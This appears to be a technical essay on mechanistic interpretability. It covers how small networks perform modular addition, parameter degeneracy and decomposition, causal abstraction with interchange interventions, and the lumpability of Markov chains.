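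The midpoint's distance from the centre varies. It is 0.26 for 10 and 3, but 0.97 for 6 and 7. The score is proportional to this distance:

$$\text{score}(c) = \big|\cos(\pi k(a-b)/p)\big|\,\cos\!\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p\big).$$

The first factor, which doesn't appear in the clock algorithm, is zero when two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, so the method fails for those pairs. For example, 10 and 4 have the same midpoint as 11 and 5, the centre of the circle, although their sums modulo 12 are 2 and 4. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

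| Measurement | Standard attention (clock) | Constant attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrangement of the numbers** | Circles | Circles |
| **Accuracy** | 100% | 100% |
| **Similarity of the output's sensitivity to the two numbers' vectors** | 33% | 99% |
| **Distance irrelevance (low if the right answer's score depends on $a-b$)** | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| **Accuracy with only three circles left** | 100% | 91.4% |

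Probing the vectors for circles would not distinguish the two networks, and neither would comparing their answers. Their output scores differ, but using the scores to tell the networks apart requires knowing what pattern to look for. Measuring how sensitive the output is to each vector tests the computation more directly. If the output depends only on the sum of the two vectors, the same small change to either one has the same effect, whereas if the network multiplies their coordinates, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other.

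Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and how these models add is mostly unknown.

The distinction between clock and pizza is now in dispute. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined the inputs to whole groups of MLP neurons that share a frequency. These inputs formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, in both networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and in most of the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained with either type of attention. They concluded that the clock algorithm does not arise naturally and that both types of network use the same algorithm. This follows *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*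 (2025), which argues that these networks all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of identifying a number by combining partial information from several cycles.

These results make it hard to defend a sharp division into two algorithms, but they don't show that the networks compute everything in the same way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also repeated the sensitivity test and found a large average difference between networks with standard and constant attention, although the two groups overlapped. They report that some neurons in the networks with standard attention also respond directly to the summed angle, which requires some multiplication. The networks seem to share a general strategy but differ in how much they multiply, so whether they use one algorithm or two depends on the level of description.

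### How the MLP doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues established that the pizza network's MLP doubles the angle by running it on every pair of numbers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out from the weights how it does this. Let $s = \pi k(a+b)/p$, which is half the summed angle. Neuron $i$ computes roughly $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(s + \phi_i))$, where the phase $\phi_i$ is fixed by its input weights. Its output weight for the candidate $c$ is roughly proportional to $\cos(2\pi kc/p + 2\phi_i)$, with exactly twice the phase. Adding up many such neurons with evenly spread phases approximates the integral

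$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(s+\phi)\big)\cos\!\big(2\pi kc/p + 2\phi\big)\,d\phi = \tfrac23 \cos\!\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p\big).$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve. With eight evenly spaced neurons, the total for the right answer would vary between about 0.60 and 0.79, depending on $s$, instead of staying at exactly 0.667. With 16, the range would narrow to between 0.65 and 0.69. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, neighbouring phases for one frequency were about 3 degrees apart.

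This explanation lets them bound the error of the approximation for all pairs of numbers, using only the phases and the weights. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of parameters, and it guarantees that the error is smaller than the typical size of the result. The bound is loose, but calculating it is a shortcut derivation in the sense used earlier, because it doesn't require running the MLP on every pair. The extra work of reading the weights makes this guarantee possible. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but that description could not guarantee anything about a pair they had not run.

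Yip and colleagues also explained why the overall scores of supposed pizza networks can look more like those of a clock. The networks use extra circles at twice the main frequencies, which compensate for the pairs on which the main circles fail.

### Many parameters for one function

Individual weights were of little use in any of these analyses. Researchers found structure only after transforming whole matrices or multiplying them together. One reason is degeneracy, meaning that many parameter settings produce the same function. This is an extreme case of multiple realisation, because the different settings produce the same behaviour on every possible input.

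A ReLU neuron provides a simple example. The small network at the beginning had the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1)$, with an output weight of 1. Multiply its input weights and bias by 10 and divide its output weight by 10:

$$0.1 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1 - 10x_2 - 10) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1).$$

All four parameters have changed, but the neuron's contribution to the output is the same for every input. For the inputs 5 and 3, its activation rises from 1 to 10, and the smaller output weight exactly cancels the increase. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that this works for any positive factor, and that reordering a layer's neurons also leaves the output unchanged. A large weight or activation therefore doesn't imply that a neuron is important.

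Attention has more freedom of this kind, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes. In each attention head (one of several units that work side by side in an attention layer), a matrix $W_V$ extracts information from one position, and a matrix $W_O$ writes it into the residual stream at another. Nothing happens between the two except a weighted average over positions, so only the product $W_O W_V$ affects the output. For any invertible matrix $S$,

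$$(W_O S)(S^{-1} W_V) = W_O W_V,$$

as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 4 in the third matrix has no meaning on its own, because the first matrix has a 1 in its place and produces the same output. In GPT-2 small, $S$ is a 64 × 64 matrix, so each of the 144 heads has 4,096 degrees of freedom that don't affect the output, or about 590,000 in total.

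One can avoid these two problems by describing the product instead of the separate matrices, or by fixing the scale of each neuron. Other forms of degeneracy depend on the data and are harder to remove. Suppose two activations are equal on every training input, and the next layer adds them with weights of 2 and 2. Weights of 3 and 1, or 4 and 0, would give the same results. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) identifies several such cases, including ReLUs that are on for the same inputs. It proposes measuring a network's effective number of parameters as $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a version of the complexity term from singular learning theory. In the simplest case, this is the total number of parameters minus the number of directions in which one can change them without affecting the outputs on the data.

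Some individual weights do have a simple role. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. They removed single weights, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model describe these cases. For 12–31% of the weights, a short description also held on new text. The share was lower in ordinary transformers. That makes sense because most changes of coordinates would fill in the zeros, so sparse training removes much of the freedom to mix weights.

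### Splitting parameters into components

Parameter decomposition looks for units larger than single weights. It treats all of a network's parameters as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of components, each a vector of the same length. Ideally, each component carries out one part of the network's computation, and the network uses only a few of them on each input.

The triangle of features shows what such a sum looks like. Its three directions are the columns of a weight matrix, which splits into

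$$\begin{pmatrix} w_1 & w_2 & w_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} w_1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & w_2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & w_3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If only the first feature is present in the input, deleting the second and third components does not change the activations. The components outnumber the neurons, so the method can in principle handle superposition.

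Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It adjusts the components to meet three goals at once:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's actual parameters.
- **Minimality:** on each input, a few components are enough to reproduce the output. The method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, runs the network with only those, and penalises any difference in the output.
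- **Simplicity:** each component uses as few directions in as few layers as possible.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy models whose mechanisms they knew. It recovered the individual features in a model of superposition, the individual functions in a network that computed more functions than it had neurons, and functions spread over more than one layer. But the method needed a lot of computation, because each component had as many parameters as the whole network, and the results were sensitive to its settings.

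Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, is cheaper because it splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads the activations along one direction, $V_c$, and writes to another, $U_c$. A separate network learns to predict how important each subcomponent is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training shrinks the unimportant subcomponents by random amounts and penalises any resulting change in the output.

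The unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination. Suppose someone writes a network's weight of 1 as 1 + 5 − 5. Removing the last two terms together changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would accept this decomposition. But removing only the −5 leaves a weight of 6, so the stricter requirement rules it out. It also rules out a decomposition with a separate component for every training example, which would reproduce every output perfectly but reveal nothing about the network.

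### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Random removals can easily miss a combination that damages the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, which also searches for the most damaging removals. It adds a penalty for subcomponents that are important on many inputs, so that one subcomponent doesn't perform several unrelated functions.

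They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text. Many had a recognisable role. In one attention layer, a subcomponent that responds to "it" works with another that responds to "is" and similar verbs. Another pair directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing that pair's contribution eliminated this attention in all the heads, which suggests that a single head would have been the wrong unit to study.

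The number of subcomponents also seems to depend less on the researcher's choices than a sparse autoencoder's dictionary size does. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available. By a slightly different count, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while in the activation-based methods they compared, it grew almost in proportion to the number available. This stability is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the method finds the right subcomponents.

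The decomposition leaves out a lot of what the model does. The original model had a loss of 2.71. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. The original model reached that level after 8–12% of its training. Comparing by training progress makes the gap look worse than the raw loss does, but it is probably fairer, because much of what a language model learns late in training improves the loss only slightly.

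The supposedly unimportant subcomponents can also matter a lot in combination. In a search for harmful removals, the output differed from the original by 0.83 nats after 20 steps and by 40 nats after 320, by which point it no longer resembled the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because a search can add up tiny effects from many parts that hardly matter in practice. But they don't know how much robustness researchers need to combine explanations of individual inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

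Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They took a subcomponent that helps to complete emoticons after a colon and changed the direction it writes to, so that the model would produce a surprised face, ":o". This worked, but the conventional method of training a small adjustment to the weights, using 947 examples, achieved the same change with fewer side effects. When trained on only ten examples, the adjustment still had smaller side effects than the hand edit on nearby text, but larger ones elsewhere. They acknowledge that they chose an unusually favourable case.

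Researchers have a list of this language model's subcomponents but don't yet know the algorithm they implement. Bushnaq and colleagues drew graphs of how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph. Researchers don't have formulas for how the subcomponents combine, as they do for the features in modular addition.

Two other methods try to make the approach more practical. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) saves computation by decomposing only the mechanisms a network uses on a chosen set of data. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) links each component to the activation features it reads or writes. It argues that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone don't determine which one matches what the network does on real inputs.

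### Inputs that nobody has sampled

The best reason to study parameters is that they determine what a network does on every input, including those no researcher has tried. On the training data, where the two activations were always equal, the network behaves identically whether their weights are 2 and 2, 3 and 1, or 4 and 0, so analyzing its activations there cannot distinguish the three cases. If a new input makes the first activation 1 and the second 0, the results are 2, 3 and 4, and someone who has read the weights can predict which one will occur.

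Bushnaq and colleagues expect this advantage to carry over to realistic models. They argue that activation-based methods replace parts of a network with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to predict how the network will behave on a different kind of data. The argument is plausible, but so far the evidence comes from toy models. Yip and colleagues' bound covers every pair of numbers without running the network on each one, as do the compact proofs for small transformers. With a modulus of 59, however, there are only 3,481 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. Nobody has yet used a parameter decomposition to predict how a language model will behave on a new kind of text and then confirmed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues measured their model's reconstruction on held-out text from the same collection as the training text.

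Existing decompositions may also be least informative about the behaviour people most want to predict, such as behaviour triggered only by a rare phrase. The method decides which subcomponents are important by testing them on data. If the phrase never appeared in that data, no subcomponent would have to represent the mechanism behind the behaviour. The subcomponents and a remainder always add up to the original weights, so the mechanism would still be somewhere in the sum, but it could be in the remainder, which the method treats as unimportant on every input.

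## Matching a high-level algorithm to a network by causal abstraction

Anyone who says that a network adds by rotating points around circles is claiming that a short algorithm is true of hundreds of thousands of parameters. The dispute over clocks and pizzas shows that people can know every weight and still disagree about which algorithm the network uses. Causal abstraction is the leading formal account of what such a claim means. Roughly, an algorithm is true of a network if changing a step of the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network always lead to matching results. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as a common language for interpretability and treat circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering as special cases.

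### Intervening and abstracting

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from those of other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. An algorithm is also a causal model. For example, an algorithm that adds three numbers might first compute $S = a + b$ and then output $S + c$. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism and holds the variable at a chosen value. If we hold $S$ at 9, the algorithm outputs $9 + c$, whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

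An alignment map specifies which network states count as which values of a high-level variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is zero if they aren't. The alignment map for the variable "$x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same" therefore gives "true" when the two activations are equal and "false" when they differ, discarding how far apart the inputs are.

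Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, and $\tau$ the map from network states to algorithm states. A second map, $\omega$, translates each intervention $i$ on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention in some stated set. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and then translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention and runs the algorithm.

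*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition doesn't locate each high-level variable in the network. A constructive abstraction does, because it assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. The groups can't overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none.

### Swapping one sum for another

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input. Suppose the algorithm is adding 1, 2 and 3, and we replace $S$ with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. That value is $4 + 5 = 9$, so the output should change from 6 to $9 + 3 = 12$.

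Now take a network with two hidden neurons and no ReLUs:

$$h_1 = 0.6(a+b) - 0.8c, \qquad h_2 = 0.8(a+b) + 0.6c, \qquad \text{output} = -0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2.$$

Its output is always $a + b + c$. On (1, 2, 3) the activations are −0.6 and 4.2, and on (4, 5, 6) they are 0.6 and 10.8. Copying only the first neuron's activation from the second run into the first gives an output of 5.76. Copying only the second neuron's gives 15.24, and copying both gives 15. None of these is 12, so $S$ is not in either neuron or in the pair as a whole.

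The network encodes $a+b$ along a direction, because the combination $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$ always equals $a+b$. Similarly, $-0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$ always equals $c$. On the input (1, 2, 3), both combinations equal 3. If we replace the first with 9, keep the second at 3 and convert back, $h_1$ and $h_2$ become 3 and 9, and the output is $-0.6 + 12.6 = 12$, which matches the algorithm's $9 + 3$. The same algebra works for any pair of inputs, so the two-step algorithm is an abstraction of this network.

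Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

An interchange intervention is a stricter test than checking whether a change has some effect, because the algorithm predicts a particular output. A component that affects the output but has a different role from the one in the algorithm should usually fail. Hu and colleagues illustrate this distinction between causal relevance and causal role with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region the singing recovers. The region is causally relevant, but the immediate disruption came from upsetting other circuits and doesn't show what the region itself does.

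### Distributed alignment search

In the small network, we could read the right directions off the weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to learn them, called distributed alignment search. The researcher proposes an algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions each variable gets. The method then looks for a rotation $R$ of the layer's activation space. For each pair of inputs, it replaces the activations with

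$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I - P) R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

and finishes the forward pass. The base is the input being processed and the source is the one that supplies the new value. $P$ keeps the rotated coordinates that belong to the variable and sets the others to zero, while $I - P$ does the reverse. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the algorithm's answer more probable, and the network's own parameters stay fixed.

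Geiger and colleagues tried this on a task from developmental psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Using distributed alignment search, they found directions for both intermediate variables with an IIA of 100%, although no assignment of the variables to separate groups of neurons had fitted exactly.

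They also fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". A variable for "the first word entails the second" again reached 100%. But the dimensions that carried it split into two parts, each identifying one of the words, so the model was storing the two words there and not the relation between them. A variable can therefore get a perfect score even if it wrongly describes what a set of dimensions represents.

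### The non-linear representation dilemma

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

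- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output results from some setting of the activations.
- The network has room for the algorithm: each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
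- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that insert values some input could have produced, the kind researchers use in practice. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The small adding network violates it, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same activations. The sum $b + c$ is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second, so no alignment map, however complicated, can find it in the network's hidden layer.

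The proof works by building the algorithm's answers into the alignment map. Suppose an adding network's hidden layer loses no information. The map first turns the activations for each input into a new list of numbers, chosen so that any single number in the list identifies the input. To swap in $S$, one takes the number assigned to $S$ from the list for (4, 5, 6) and puts it into the list for (1, 2, 3). The mixed list contains numbers that identify two different inputs, so no ordinary input would produce it. Whoever designs the map is therefore free to choose which activations the mixed list is turned back into. They can work out that the algorithm would answer 12 and pick any unused activations for which the network outputs 12. There are always enough to choose from, because there are only countably many mixed lists and uncountably many available activations for each output.

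This works even if the network doesn't compute $S$ anywhere. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so they tried training invertible neural networks as alignment maps.

The network trained on the task with two pairs had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate. With rotations, the IIA for the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had finished using the intermediate variables by then. With the more powerful maps, IIA was close to 100% in all three layers. Even in a network with random weights, these maps reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

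Sutter and colleagues also tested four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the invertible networks reached an IIA of 100% on all four models while they were still untrained. The largest model began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer alignment map fitted the algorithm to the model almost perfectly at every stage of training. The IIA of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

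These untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A map can still score 100% because IIA measures the model's output after an intervention, and the map can use the intervention to supply the answer. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

Linear maps may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, but unrestricted maps fit almost anything. Between these extremes, a more complex map usually fits better, and no principle determines how much extra complexity a better fit justifies. Researchers debated the same tradeoff for complex probes and never resolved it.

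### Several explanations of one network

Restricting the maps to rotations doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. For example, a network might copy $a$, $b$ and $c$ into three hidden neurons and add all three at the output. One rotation gives $a + b$ its own coordinate (up to a constant), with $a - b$ and $c$ in the others. Swapping that coordinate always has the effect predicted by an algorithm that computes $a + b$ first and then adds $c$. Another rotation does the same for an algorithm that starts with $b + c$. The network therefore fits both algorithms, although it adds all three numbers in a single step. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several alignment maps even for one network and one algorithm.

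*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) counted the alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. On the input (1, 1), the intermediate values are 1 and 0 in the first method but both 0 in the second, so the two methods are incompatible accounts of what the neurons compute.

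In one search, Méloux and colleagues started from the network and looked for circuits, here meaning parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. They found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the other search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

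As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations increased from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Large models trained on many tasks may therefore have fewer competing explanations, but nobody can run the same count on them. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

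Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, and point to Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Having several equally good explanations may do no harm if someone only wants to predict or control a network. The comparison with physics is less reassuring if the explanations agree only on the inputs and interventions that people have tested, because two of them could then make different predictions about a new input.

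### What would justify restricting the maps?

The argument for linear maps is that the next layer can read a linear feature in one step, so the network could use what the map finds. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that they know of no variable that a pretrained large language model has been shown to represent nonlinearly, although some linear features take up more than one dimension. Some smaller networks do represent variables nonlinearly. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that a vector's direction encoded the symbol while its length encoded the position, which a search limited to rotations would have missed.

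Linear maps can also pick out variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows this with a direction halfway between a neuron that affects the output and an extra neuron that doesn't. Suppose the output depends on an activation $u$, which is 0 on all the inputs being tested. Another activation, $v$, is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but no later layer uses it. An alignment map that assigns "in French" to the sum $u + v$ gives −1 for an English sentence and 1 for a French one. Changing the English sentence's sum to 1, while keeping $u - v$ at 1, makes $u = 1$ and $v = 0$. This changes the output, so the network appears to use the language of the text even though it doesn't.

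Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described illusions of this kind in 2024. Some of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search replied that the direction still lets people predict and control the output. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the variable on ordinary inputs. One can settle this by intervening on $u$ and $v$ separately or by examining their outgoing weights.

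Another remedy is to accept any map that works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues repeated the language-model experiment with different names in the training and test data. Even the complex maps now failed on the untrained model. On the fully trained model, they still scored 100%, and rotations did fairly well. This is the best evidence of a real difference between the trained and untrained models, and it didn't require restricting the maps to linear ones.

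The result also shows that the outcome of a test on new sentences depends on what is new about them. In the original experiment, the test sentences were new but their names were familiar, and a random model passed. Maps that work on new names might still fail on a different kind of sentence. Testing on new names distinguished a trained model from a random one, which is easier than deciding between two algorithms that both fit a trained model.

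### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, saying that an object carries out a given computation becomes trivial. David Chalmers replied that, for an object to carry out a computation, its parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is an even stronger triviality argument, because it applies to accounts that include causal requirements of this kind.

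They respond by distinguishing between implementing an algorithm and explaining a system. They say that a network implements an algorithm if redescribing the network's activations with a map from some permitted class makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the network. They accept that if all maps are permitted, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm for its task. People can still use each map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They suggest that the maps were hard to learn in practice, but this fits the results for only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the two-pair task. That algorithm's single variable was a copy of the first object, and IIA stayed at about 50% with every type of map.

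An odd circuit for the same task illustrates the gap between implementing an algorithm and being explained by it. The circuit computes whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer from all four objects in one step, without checking the second pair separately. One can still infer whether the second pair matches from the two values the circuit computes. But to change "the first pair matches" while leaving "the second pair matches" alone, one has to rewire the circuit so that its final answer depends on different inputs, not just set a value. On a permissive definition, this circuit implements the obvious algorithm, but many people would hesitate to say that the algorithm explains its success.

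For Geiger, Harding and Icard, a good explanation also lets people predict what a system will do in new situations, including after further training. If a child solves the two-pair task with shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, they should also manage it with arrows. Similarly, Jing Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that variables located with linear maps helped to predict which variants of a task a language model would get right. One task was to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira. On Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, the appropriate restriction on the maps depends on the system and on what people want to predict, so it need not always be linearity.

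That seems right but incomplete. One learns that a map generalises by trying it on new inputs, but people often want an explanation precisely because they can't try the inputs that worry them. To trust a map in advance, they need some reason to think that the network will process new inputs in the same way. Geiger, Harding and Icard make a similar point when they call for a better understanding of how systems work and learn. The reason must therefore include facts about the implementation, though these can be general. For example, every layer begins with weighted sums whatever the network's parameters are, which gives some support to linear maps. Ruling out a parasitic direction requires more specific facts about which activations later layers use.

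In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define faithfulness in terms of a network's internal computation as well as its outputs. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, an explanation based on the clock algorithm could be behaviourally faithful to a pizza network without being explanatorily faithful to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal explanatorily faithful explanation the ur-explanation, and argue that each network has only one.

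The uniqueness claim may apply only to descriptions that stay close to a network's activations, in which case it is compatible with the 45,543 interpretations of one small network. A network produces only one set of activations on each input, so such a description may well be unique. Describing the activations in terms of fewer, more meaningful variables again raises the question of which alignment maps to allow, because one needs a map to check whether a step such as "compute $a + b$" matches a layer's activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people are able to understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They conjecture that people can, and call this the principle of explanatory optimism.

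### Agreement between levels without a derivation

Causal abstraction requires the two levels to agree, but it doesn't require a shortcut for deriving one from the other. A glider gun reliably emits one glider every 46 steps, although nobody knows how to derive that rule without running the gun. Likewise, a variable in a neural network could be weakly emergent and still match a high-level algorithm perfectly.

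Measuring IIA is a form of simulation, because each test takes one forward pass for the base, one for the source, and one to finish the computation after the swap. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, so a computer can check them all. But there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens, and so about $10^{94}$ pairs, of which researchers can test only a sample. A high IIA in a language model is therefore a generalisation from past runs, like the law of collapse in 3-3 Life. The match for the adding network with two neurons has a shortcut derivation, since a few lines of algebra established it for all inputs.

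Once an algorithm fits a network, it may predict the network's behavior with much less computation than running the network. It counts as a shortcut from the parameters, in Bedau's sense, only if someone has also derived the fit from the parameters. Otherwise, the reason to trust its predictions is that it matched the network on tested inputs, and this holds as long as new inputs resemble those.

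How much the high-level model reduces computation also depends on how much computation the alignment map requires. With a rotation, finding the value of $S$ takes a single dot product. With the maps in the proof, one has to identify the input from its serial number and then add $a$ and $b$ oneself, so the network's activations serve only as a label for the input. The high-level model agrees with the network under every permitted intervention, but anyone using it has to carry out the whole algorithm with no help from what the network has computed.

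## Grouping low-level variables into self-contained high-level descriptions

Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm and checks whether a network matches it. One can also start with the low-level states, group them as an alignment map does, and check whether the groups follow laws of their own. A high-level description is self-contained if its own past predicts its future as well as the full low-level detail would. The stream of gliders from a glider gun has such a description, unlike a stream that forms by accident. For most systems, finding out whether one exists takes some calculation.

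### Merging two states of a Markov chain

A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Suppose a chain has three states, A, B and C, and we want to merge A and B into one state, M. This works only if A and B have the same probability of moving to C. The two chains below differ only in what happens after B.

| Current state | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
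|---|---|---|---|
| **A (both chains)** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **B (chain 1)** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **B (chain 2)** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **C (both chains)** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

Chain 1 moves from M to C with probability 0.3, whether it is in A or B, and from C to M with probability 0.4. These two probabilities are enough to predict the sequence of Ms and Cs without tracking movements between A and B.

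In chain 2, M has no fixed probability of moving to C. A chain that has just left C must be in A, so its probability of moving back to C is 0.3. If it is still in M one step later, it is in B with probability 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and the probability of moving to C rises to 0.64. Knowing the chain's past therefore helps predict whether it will move to C, but knowing whether it is in A or B helps more.

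In general, any two states in the same group must have the same total probability of moving into each group. Such a grouping is called strongly lumpable. A weakly lumpable grouping gives a self-contained description only under suitable starting conditions. Suppose A moves to C with probability 0.3 and B moves to C with probability 0.7, but a chain that moves to M from any state is equally likely to land in A or B. If the chain also starts with equal chances of A and B, M moves to C with probability 0.5 whatever the history. This holds while the chain runs undisturbed, but if someone puts the chain in A by hand, the probability is 0.3.

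When a grouping fails, there may be no single correct set of high-level probabilities. For chain 2, averaging A and B equally gives a probability of 0.5 that M moves to C, while fitting to a long record of the chain gives about 0.47. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) explains that averaging and fitting agree when the high level is self-contained. For approximate groupings, it recommends checking both how well the high level reproduces its own dynamics and how well a high-level state can stand in for the low-level states it summarises.

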